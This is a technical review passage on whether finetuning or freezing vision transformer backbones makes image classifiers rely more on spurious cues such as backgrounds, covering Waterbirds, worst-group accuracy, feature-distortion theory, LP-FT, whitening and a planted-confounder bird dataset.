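# Finetuned and frozen vision transformers under spurious correlations

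## Finetuning, frozen features and confounding features

Transfer learning in computer vision reuses a neural network trained on a large image collection for a second, usually smaller task, such as telling bird species apart or finding disease in X-rays. The pretrained network, or backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called the feature vector. A small classifier on top, called the head, turns that vector into a label. Finetuning updates all the backbone's weights on the new images. Leaving those weights unchanged and training only a head on the frozen features takes less computation.

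Finetuning and freezing the features can both fail when the new images contain a cue that correlates with the label but doesn't define it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a network can score well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and fail on scans from anywhere else. It is not obvious in advance whether finetuning or freezing is more vulnerable to this problem.

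### From patches to one feature vector

The backbones are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and feeds them, in place of words, to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a 384 × 384 image with 16-pixel patches, which has 576 patches.

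A learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ maps the pixel values of each patch to a vector of fixed length $D$. The network then adds a position embedding to each vector, a learned marker of where in the image the patch belongs. At the front of the sequence goes one extra learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no patch at all. Write $x_i$ for the pixel values of patch $i$, $t$ for the class token and $q_i$ for the position embeddings, of which the class token gets one too. The input to the first layer is then the sequence

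$$Z_0 = (\,t + q_0,\ \ \mathbf{E}x_1 + q_1,\ \ \dots,\ \ \mathbf{E}x_N + q_N\,)$$

and each layer $\ell$ applies two steps to it:

$$U_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z_{\ell-1})), \qquad Z_\ell = U_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(U_\ell))$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, in which every vector in the sequence takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each vector on its own, and LN is a normalisation step. The feature vector is the normalised state of the class token after the last layer. In ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, this vector has $D = 768$ entries. Because attention spans the full image in every layer, the class token can use information from a patch of open water as easily as from a patch showing a bird's beak.

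The information in those 768 numbers depends on the pretraining. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used supervised pretraining, in which people or automatic pipelines supply a class label for every image and the backbone learns features that separate the classes. Their largest dataset held 303 million images. Self-supervised models of the DINO family use no labels. A student network receives one crop of a photograph, and training pulls its output towards that of a slowly updated copy of the network, which receives another crop of the same photograph. Models of the CLIP family learn from captioned images. An image backbone and a text encoder train together until an image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

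None of these objectives penalises a backbone for encoding the background of an image, and each can reward it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that most ImageNet images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers. Captions often name the setting, and two crops of one photograph usually share it. Freezing a backbone preserves any background features it learned this way.

### What each method trains

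For finetuning, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the pretraining head with a new linear layer of size $D \times K$, where $K$ is the number of classes in the new task, and continue training the whole network. The practice has not changed much, and *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) describes the same head replacement. With ViT-Base and two classes, finetuning adjusts about 86 million backbone parameters and 1,538 head parameters (768 weights and one bias per class).

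A linear probe trains only those 1,538 parameters. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) extracted feature vectors from 18 pretrained networks, without finetuning them on the new task, and fitted a linear classifier to the vectors. The fit can be very quick. Dosovitskiy and colleagues sometimes used regularised least squares, which can be solved exactly without iterative training.

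The simplest prototype classifier trains no weights. It stores the feature vectors of some labelled examples, or the centres of clusters of those vectors, and gives a new image the class of the nearest one. Plain distance counts every direction in feature space, including any that encode the background, so two images may be close mainly because both show a forest. A linear head can learn a small weight for such a direction. Some variants do train the prototypes. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), one learned prototype for water birds groups standing gulls across a wide range of backgrounds, while another groups seabirds that appear in bamboo or other land scenes.

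Two other procedures are easy to confuse with these. Partial updating trains only some of the backbone's layers, or small modules added to it. Last-layer retraining finetunes the whole model, then replaces the head with a new one trained on data in which the misleading cue is absent or balanced. The backbone stays fixed during that second step, but it has already been finetuned, so last-layer retraining does not test frozen features.

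### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A core feature is a property of the image that defines the label, such as the shape of a bird. A confounding feature, also called a spurious feature or confounder, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it, and this correlation is called spurious. Ghosal and colleagues model an image as $x = \rho(z^{inv}, z^{e})$, where $z^{inv}$ holds the features that matter for the label, $z^{e}$ holds features that depend on the environment where the picture was taken, and $\rho$ renders both into pixels. A classifier receives only $x$ and must learn from the training examples which features to use.

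The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species and divided the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards) and landbirds (everything else). Using the pixel-level outlines that come with the collection, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set 95% of each class sits on the matching background and 5% on the other. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the four resulting groups:

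| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both print these four numbers against the wrong groups, so that 3,498 appears as the count of waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

Consider a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. On the training images it is right 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 times out of 4,795, which is 95.0%. It is also wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird over land. Average accuracy hides this completely, and for that reason researchers report worst-group accuracy beside it. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data, then

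$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g$$

and the background-only classifier scores 95.0% on the first and 0% on the second.

Trained networks can come surprisingly close to that. Sagawa and colleagues finetuned a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that predates vision transformers, and obtained 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped after one pass over the training images, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The average can stay high because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so losing 40 points of accuracy on them lowers the average by less than half a point.

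Unlike the training set, the test set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024). The background-only classifier would get exactly half of these images right. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, which brings this classifier's average back to 95%. Mehta and colleagues weight all test images equally, so their averages are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. The even split also makes the worst group large enough to measure. At 60% accuracy on 642 images, the sampling error is about 1.9 points. If the test set had kept the 95-to-5 pairing, only about 64 waterbirds would appear on land, and the error would be about 6 points. Even with 642 images, a gap of one or two points in worst-group accuracy between two methods means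 little unless it persists over repeated runs.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Low worst-group accuracy shows that a classifier fails where the correlation breaks, but not which part of the network is at fault. Suppose, as a simplification, that the feature vector holds one number $c$ for the bird and one number $s$ for the background, and that the head computes the score $\alpha c + \beta s$. There are then three separate questions: whether the features contain $s$, how large $\beta$ is relative to $\alpha$, and whether finetuning changed either of these. Claims about finetuning and confounders often conflate them.

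One can test whether features contain the confounder by trying to decode it from them. Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the background, instead of the bird, from the features of a ResNet-50 finetuned on Waterbirds, and it reached about 91% worst-group accuracy. The features clearly encode the background, but that alone does no harm, because a classification head can assign it zero weight.

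Testing whether the head uses the confounder requires changing either the image or the head. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the image. Their ResNet-50, finetuned on the standard training set, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with uniform grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the same grey images, so the first network had learned the bird features almost as well, but the background overrode them in its predictions. They also found that the network's class scores are close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone, which is roughly the form of the simplified model above. In a companion experiment with paired images, however, they warn that a network may treat a blank region as evidence for one class. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping land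 for water behind the same bird and counting how often a correct prediction remains correct.

Changing the head while keeping the backbone fixed separates their effects more cleanly. Mehta and colleagues fitted a linear head to the frozen features of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 using the skewed Waterbirds training set, and got 69.7% worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues also used frozen features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, but fitted the head on held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and got 88.2%. The fitting procedures differ in other details, but the data used to fit the head probably accounts for most of the gap. Freezing the features does not by itself protect a model if its head learns from confounded images.

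Determining whether finetuning made matters worse requires comparing the same backbone before and after. Izmailov and colleagues did this for a wide range of networks. On Waterbirds, the background did not become consistently easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the confounder is gender, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks, contrary to what one would expect if finetuning always strengthened the confounder. These findings concern the content of the features and leave open whether a head trained together with the backbone on skewed data relies on the confounder more than a linear probe does. Testing that fairly requires using the same pretrained backbone and the same training images for both.

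Finetuning can also do harm without a confounder, through feature-space overfitting, in which the features change to fit the finetuning set and become less useful on other data. Either this or reliance on a confounder could lower accuracy on new images, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to distinguish them.

### The question and the evidence on it

The question is whether finetuning a vision transformer on confounded images makes its predictions depend more on the confounder than if the same backbone were frozen and only a head were trained on its features, and when freezing is safer.

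Feature distortion is one possible mechanism. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that finetuning distorts the features of linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the shift in the data is large. Finetuning then does worse than a linear probe out-of-distribution (on test images from a different source than the training images) but better in-distribution (on images from the same source). The shift in that proof need not be a confounder. Experiments in which researchers plant a confounder, in bird photographs for example, test that case directly, but the cue is artificial. Measurements in feature space can show that finetuning moved the features without showing how the movement affects predictions. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds score the predictions, but the pretraining data may already cover the task. Izmailov and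 colleagues note that ImageNet-22k has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. Images from new hospitals, cameras and image generators are closest to actual use, but several things change at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a result. Methods that update only part of the backbone, or that limit how far it moves, can help test whether the amount of updating is what matters.

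## What theory predicts about updating or freezing pretrained features

The clearest theoretical case for freezing comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, which traces feature distortion in a model small enough to work through by hand. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ with $d$ entries into $k$ features, and the head is a vector $v$ with one weight per feature. The prediction is

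$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The true labels have the same form, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and pretraining supplies a starting matrix $B_0$ near $B_\star$. Linear probing trains only $v$, while finetuning trains both $v$ and $B$. Both use gradient descent on the squared error with vanishingly small steps.

### Why finetuning distorts features

Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $Y$. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the backbone is

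$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. Multiplying the gradient by $u$ also gives zero, so training never changes $Bu$. Finetuning therefore changes the features only within the span of the training inputs (all directions formed by scaling and adding them). The head adapts to these changed features, but on inputs from outside the span, the same head multiplies features that training left unchanged.

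An invented example with two inputs and one feature shows how finetuning can damage a pretrained feature. Let the true function be $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the pretrained feature be $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which points in exactly the right direction. Let $x_2$ be zero in all the training data. A linear probe fits those data with a head weight of 5 and then predicts $3x_1 + 4x_2$, which is correct everywhere. Finetuning from a head weight of zero changes both the head weight $v$ and the first coefficient $b_1$. Gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −0.36, and a perfect fit requires $v b_1 = 3$, so $b_1 \approx 1.78$ and $v \approx 1.68$. The second coefficient stays at 0.8 because $x_2$ is zero throughout training. The finetuned model therefore predicts $3x_1 + 1.34x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but gives $x_2$ only about a third of its correct weight.

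The head's starting point causes the problem. If $v$ had started at 5, the training error would have been zero and neither the head nor the features would have changed. A head that starts at zero or at random values must change a lot, and the features change along with it. Stopping early does not help. For the weight on $x_2$ to be right, $v$ would have to reach 5, and by then $b_1$ would have grown to about 5.04 and the weight on $x_1$ would be about 25 instead of 3.

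The general theorem rests on the same dilemma and holds at every moment of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

$L_{\text{ood}}$ is the finetuned model's out-of-distribution error, and $w_\star$ is the true function written as a single vector of input weights. $\Sigma$ describes how the out-of-distribution inputs spread across directions, and its smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive only if the inputs cover every direction. $\theta$ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features use and the directions outside the training span. The quantity $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the best one, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features.

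Both conditions follow from the formula. The shift has to be large, meaning that test inputs have parts outside the span of the training inputs. The pretrained features also have to be good, because with a large $\epsilon$ the right-hand side turns negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. A companion result shows that as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, the out-of-distribution error of the probe, which keeps the features frozen, becomes negligible relative to that of the finetuned model. In-distribution, finetuning does better. If the pretrained features contain any error, no head on top of them fits the training data exactly, but finetuning can adjust the features until one does.

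### Ten distribution shifts

The paper tests these predictions on real networks, with six training sets and ten test sets. Finetuning was more accurate in-distribution, with an average of 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probes. Out-of-distribution it fell behind by about seven points:

| Training images | Test images | Finetuned (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 |
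| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a near replica | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes of the same classes | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a near replica | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
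| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Finetuning won only on the two test sets that closely copy their training sets, as the theory predicts for a small shift. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which account for 60 of the 69 points separating the two columns in total. The other seven rows differ by little more than a point on average.

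Only the four ImageNet rows use a vision transformer, a CLIP ViT-B/16, and on those rows probing beats finetuning by about ten points. The other rows use a ResNet-50. The paper also tested the transformer on Living-17, where finetuning and probing were nearly level in-distribution (97.8% and 97.5%), but probing led by 87.6% to 81.5% on the unfamiliar subtypes.

Further experiments remove one condition at a time. With a weaker pretrained model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower, finetuning beat the probe on the Living-17 shift, 71% to 66%, so the advantage of freezing seems to depend on good features. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on out-of-distribution data, which a practitioner would not normally have, raised finetuning to 61.3% on average. This was still below the probe's 67.1%, but it put finetuning ahead on the satellite images.

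The evidence on the mechanism itself is weaker. If finetuning distorts features, it should move the features of training-like images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On Living-17, the average movement was 0.0188 for training-like images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, which is 11% less. The difference is in the predicted direction and exceeds the measurement error, but it is much smaller than in the linear model, where features do not move at all outside the training span. On the satellite data, the features of unfamiliar images moved further than those of training-like ones.

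### Training the head first

If a poorly initialized head causes the distortion, the remedy is to find a good head before updating the backbone. The paper's method, LP-FT, trains a linear probe and then uses its head as the starting point for finetuning the whole network. In the two-input example, the head would start at 5 and the backbone would not change. The formal proof covers only this case, in which the pretrained features are perfect and the finetuning stage changes nothing. The support for LP-FT with imperfect features is experimental.

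In experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution, both higher than either method achieved alone. On Living-17, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary finetuning did. On the transformer version of that test, it recovered most of the accuracy lost by ordinary finetuning, reaching 86.1% on unfamiliar subtypes, slightly below the plain probe. Raising the head's learning rate or penalising movement away from the pretrained weights also closed part of the gap on Living-17, though LP-FT did better. Adapters and weight averaging are other ways to limit how much finetuning changes the model.

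### An illustration with a confounder

The distortion theorem is about directions that are absent from the training data and contribute no gradient to the backbone. It does not cover confounders, which are present in the training data and contribute a strong gradient. The following illustration extends the reasoning to confounders, but it is not a published result.

Let the model add up two inputs, a core input $x_c$ and a confounding input $x_s$, each with a backbone scale $a$ and a head weight $w$:

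$$f(x) = w_c a_c x_c + w_s a_s x_s$$

Suppose pretraining has left the core input with a scale of 1 and the confounder with a scale of 0.1, and let both head weights start at zero. Write $r(t)$ for the strength with which the loss, at time $t$, pushes the product $wa$ of a given input upwards, and $R$ for the total of $r$ over training. For each input, gradient descent with tiny steps then gives

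$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,r, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w\,r$$

A probe uses only the first equation, because $a$ is fixed. Its head weight grows to $aR$, and the total weight on the input is $a^2R$. Under finetuning, $w$ and $a$ each determine how fast the other grows. The solution is $w = a_0\sinh R$ and $a = a_0\cosh R$, where $a_0$ is the pretrained scale, so the total weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}a_0^2\sinh(2R)$. The two totals are nearly equal when $R$ is small, but the finetuned total grows exponentially when $R$ is large.

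| | Core weight ($a_0 = 1$, $R = 1$) | Confounder weight ($a_0 = 0.1$, $R = 3$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 1.00 | 0.03 | 33 to 1 |
| Finetuned | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.8 to 1 |

With a frozen backbone, the confounder's small pretrained scale limits the model's reliance on it, even though its training signal is three times as strong. Finetuning lets that signal enlarge the scale. If both inputs have the same $R$, the ratio is 100 to 1 under either method, so updating the backbone favours whichever input has the stronger signal in the new data, whether or not it is a confounder. Finetuning is therefore the better choice when the backbone encodes the background strongly and the bird weakly but the bird has the stronger signal. In that case a frozen probe relies on the background over the bird by 33 to 1, and finetuning cuts the ratio to 1.8 to 1.

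Fixing $R$ in advance is a large simplification. In real training, $r$ depends on the remaining error, which both inputs share, so putting weight on one reduces the signal to the other. A finetuned model also fits faster, so its signal fades sooner, whereas a probe that trains for longer accumulates a larger $R$. With squared error and two inputs that are not copies of each other, both methods reach the same weights if trained to convergence, because only one pair of weights minimises the loss. The table therefore describes training that stops earlier. In networks with many more parameters than training images, different solutions can fit equally well, and the path training takes can determine which one it reaches.

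The threefold signal also needs an explanation. If both inputs took only the values +1 and −1, and the core input always agreed with the label while the confounder agreed 95% of the time, the confounder's initial signal would be 0.9, weaker than the core input's signal of 1. To dominate, the confounder has to vary more strongly across images, be easier to compute, or predict the training labels more reliably than the core feature does.

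### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on simple patterns that predict the label, even when a more complicated pattern predicts it better. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, describe it in terms of each feature's share of the gradient. Features that are "easy to learn and bad", such as grass in photographs of cows, take up a large part of each update although they are inaccurate. A network can learn to identify cows by the grass and then memorise the few that stand in a desert.

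Their theorem covers a related case, a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images. Each image contains one informative patch and one patch of strong random noise. When some of the informative patterns are rare, the network learns the common ones and fits the remaining images using their noise. A nonlinear network does this at signal levels where a linear model would not, which gives a reason to expect joint training to be more prone to this failure than training only a linear head. However, the noise has no consistent link with the label, so it is not a confounder.

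LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result for an actual confounder in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their inputs are strings of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal. Neither value alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the confounder. It agrees with the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the network needs only a single weight to use it. They train both layers of a two-layer network together, starting from small random weights.

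Training begins with a very short phase in which the signs of the two layers line up. The confounder's weight then grows exponentially. The core feature's weight also grows, but its initial gradient is much smaller. Once the network classifies most examples correctly using the confounder, the errors on those examples shrink, and so does the gradient that would have strengthened the core feature. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the confounder agrees with the label and 0% on the others, even though there were enough examples to learn the core feature if the confounder had been absent.

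The proof requires an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ falling towards zero as $d$ grows. In simulations with constant $\lambda$, the network still learns the confounder first, but the exceptions eventually reduce its weight and the core feature can overtake it. Some neurons then specialise in the core feature while others keep the confounder, which never fully disappears.

For one idealised neuron LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the core feature catches up:

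$$\tau = \frac{\log\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

$s_0$ is the starting strength of the core feature, and $\tau$ is the number of training steps times the learning rate. With $s_0 = 0.01$, the formula gives a time of about 18 for 5% exceptions, as in Waterbirds, and about 59 for 1% exceptions. Raising $s_0$ to 0.1 at 5% exceptions shortens the time to about 10. This suggests that a pretrained backbone may be less affected than the theorem implies, because it has often already learned the core feature. The theorem starts from random weights, so it explains how joint training can come to rely on a confounder but does not compare finetuning with freezing.

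### When the core feature is the noisier one

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) come closer to that comparison in *Freeze then Train*. They find that whether last-layer retraining can still recover the core feature after finetuning on confounded data depends on how reliable the features are, rather than how simple they are.

In their linear model the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. During training the confounder equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$, and at test time it is noise alone. The predictor with the lowest training error uses both, and gives the core feature the share

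$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

If the core noise has variance 1 and the confounder noise has variance 4, then $\alpha = 0.8$. A network that compresses everything into one feature then makes that feature 80% core and 20% confounder, and a new head has to scale it up by 1.25 to restore the core signal. This raises the confounder's share to 0.25. Since the confounder is now pure noise, it adds $0.25^2 \times 4 = 0.25$ to an unavoidable error variance of 1, so the error is 1.25 times the best possible. The theorem gives the same factor in general. As training goes on, the error after retraining is at most $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the best possible. If the two variances are exchanged, the feature is only 20% core. The theory then gives a lower bound on the error instead of an upper bound, and the excess error grows with $\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$.

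To test this, Ye and colleagues flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels, which makes the birds a less reliable guide and leaves the reliability of the background unchanged. They compared a ResNet-50 finetuned on those labels with its frozen ImageNet features, and with a hybrid in which half the features stay frozen. Every version then received a new head, fitted on images with balanced backgrounds. The figures are accuracies on the worse of the two backgrounds, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracy over four groups:

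| Flipped labels | Finetuned (%) | Half frozen (%) | Frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 2% | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 8% | 88.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Finetuned features went from better to worse than frozen ones when between 4% and 6% of labels were flipped. The theory predicts this change at 5%, the share of mismatched backgrounds. The results on CelebA fit the theory less closely, since finetuning's advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 as the noise increased, but finetuning never fell behind. In a third dataset, which joins a photograph to a handwritten digit that acts as the confounder, the effect of finetuning ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

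The hybrid method, which gives the paper its name, first selects the main directions of variation in the pretrained features, without using labels, and freezes them. It then trains a second copy of the backbone to supply the remaining features. In the linear model, this reaches the lowest possible test error under almost any combination of noise levels, provided that it freezes enough directions to contain the core signal. The experiment suggests that unreliable labels are a reason to freeze, because they make finetuning riskier. But all the heads in the experiment were trained on balanced data, so it measures only what the features retain.

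### Why a frozen probe can still use a weak confounder

Freezing fixes the scale $a$ of a confounder but leaves the head weight $w$ free, and over a long enough run $w$ can make up for a small $a$. With squared error, the share $\alpha$ above depends on the noise in the two inputs, not on how strongly the backbone encodes them. If the confounder's scale is 0.1, its weight in a fully trained head is ten times larger than it would be at a scale of 1.

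The argument needs another step for the logistic loss, which classifiers usually minimise. If a head separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero. Images that the head already classifies confidently soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the hardest images determine the direction of the weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier theoretical result that this direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

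Another small illustration shows what the hardest images can do. Let the bird feature be +1 or −1 when the bird is visible and 0 when reeds hide it, and let the background feature be +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose the training set contains visible birds on the matching background, hidden birds on the matching background and visible birds on the wrong one. The head must then satisfy

$$w_c + 0.1w_s \ge 1, \qquad 0.1w_s \ge 1, \qquad w_c - 0.1w_s \ge 1$$

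The shortest solution is $w_s = 10$ and $w_c = 2$. Early in training, the bird outweighs the background by roughly 100 to 1, as in the earlier example with equal signals, but at convergence the ratio is 2 to 1. A new image with a partly visible bird, at 0.4, on the wrong background gets a score of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the wrong label. The hidden birds cause this error, because those images can be classified only from the background. LP-FT does not prevent it, because its second stage starts from the same head.

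A penalty on the size of the weights changes the outcome. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the usual squared penalty in coordinates that give every direction of the features the same variance. If $\lambda_k$ is the original variance of direction $k$ and $u_k$ the head's weight in the new coordinates, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Using a low-variance direction adds more to the penalty, so the penalty limits reliance on a confounder that the backbone encodes weakly. The same formula favours a confounder that accounts for much of the variance, as a background may well do. The max-margin classifier minimises the same sum and so has the same preference, but in the hidden-bird example the constraints rule out any solution with a smaller sum.

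As a remedy, Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the features to have equal variance in all directions before the head trains on them. Their simulation includes about 2,000 noise features and a confounder that agrees with the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the core feature. Without whitening, the classifier relied on the confounder and used the noise features to fit the examples where the confounder disagreed with the label. Their theorem implies that, with whitening, the core feature in this setup contributes about 46 times as much to the score as the confounder.

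On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, but the backbone was a ResNet-50 already finetuned on the benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence about frozen pretrained features. Whitening also relies on the confounder being the high-variance feature. If pretraining encoded the confounder only weakly, whitening scales it up to match the other features and removes the confounder's disadvantage, which was what made freezing attractive.

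### Confounders that pretraining brings along

The distortion theorem assumes that the pretrained features are good. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where they are not. Its first lemma restates the familiar problem that a model trained from random weights on data with a confounder ends up with a non-zero weight on that confounder. The second lemma, taken from earlier work, covers a model that already has such a weight from pretraining. If the confounding input is zero throughout the finetuning data, its weight receives no gradient, so finetuning cannot remove the weight. Together, the lemmas imply that if the pretrained model has one confounder and the finetuning data has a different one, the finetuned model ends up with non-zero weights on both.

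The second lemma uses the same fact as the distortion theorem, that training does not change unseen directions. Whether this favors finetuning depends on what those directions contain. In the earlier example, finetuning turned $3x_1 + 4x_2$ into $3x_1 + 1.34x_2$. If the true function is instead $3x_1$, and $x_2$ is a background cue that pretraining mixed into the feature, the probe keeps the full unwanted weight of 4 on $x_2$, while finetuning reduces it to 1.34. Finetuning still relies on the confounder, but less than the probe does. The same reduction made it do worse when $x_2$ was useful.

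In a result that fits their corollary, Roh and colleagues finetuned a language model on movie and product recommendations and found that over 20 distribution shifts it did worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch. Finetuning can therefore combine the weaknesses of its two sources. The experiment used text rather than images, though, and did not identify the features responsible. The corollary also applies only when the two confounders differ. When the same cue is predictive in both the pretraining and finetuning data, as backgrounds can be in Waterbirds, the outcome depends on how strongly the backbone already encodes that cue and how much further the new labels reinforce it.

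## Experiments that plant a confounder in the training data

Researchers who plant a confounder know which images contain it, how strongly it correlates with the label and whether it appears at test time. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how strongly a backbone encodes a confounder or how much that confounder helps predict the new labels. Researchers can plant the confounder in the finetuning images to test whether updating the backbone makes the model rely on a new cue, or in the pretraining data to test whether the finetuned model inherits the cue.

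### Coloured squares on five bird classes

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built a small dataset with a confounder in the training images. They used the first five classes of CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. The classes are three albatrosses (black-footed, Laysan and sooty), the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. For three of the five classes, they drew a coloured square of fixed size at a random position on every training image. Each of these classes has its own colour, so blue squares appear only on crested auklets. The other two classes and all the test images have no squares.

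Confounded CUB, as later work calls it, is a harsher test than Waterbirds because of its training images, but a milder one because of its test images. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background still makes some errors during training. The squares in Confounded CUB have no exceptions, so a network that uses only their colour makes no training errors on the three marked classes, and the training loss then gives no advantage to using the bird's shape. At test time, the square is missing, whereas the wrong background in Waterbirds is evidence for the wrong class.

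A classifier that recognised the marked classes by their squares alone would get all of their test images wrong, and with classes of equal size its accuracy could not exceed 40%. Studies on this dataset report the F1 score instead of accuracy. For one class, F1 combines the precision $p$, which is the share of images assigned to the class that belong there, with the recall $r$, the share of the class's images that the classifier finds:

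$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Suppose this classifier labels every bird of the two unmarked classes correctly and splits the birds of the three marked classes evenly between those two labels. Each unmarked class then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 57%, while each marked class has an F1 of zero. The average F1 over all five classes is about 23%, so a score far above that means the classifier still uses the birds to some extent.

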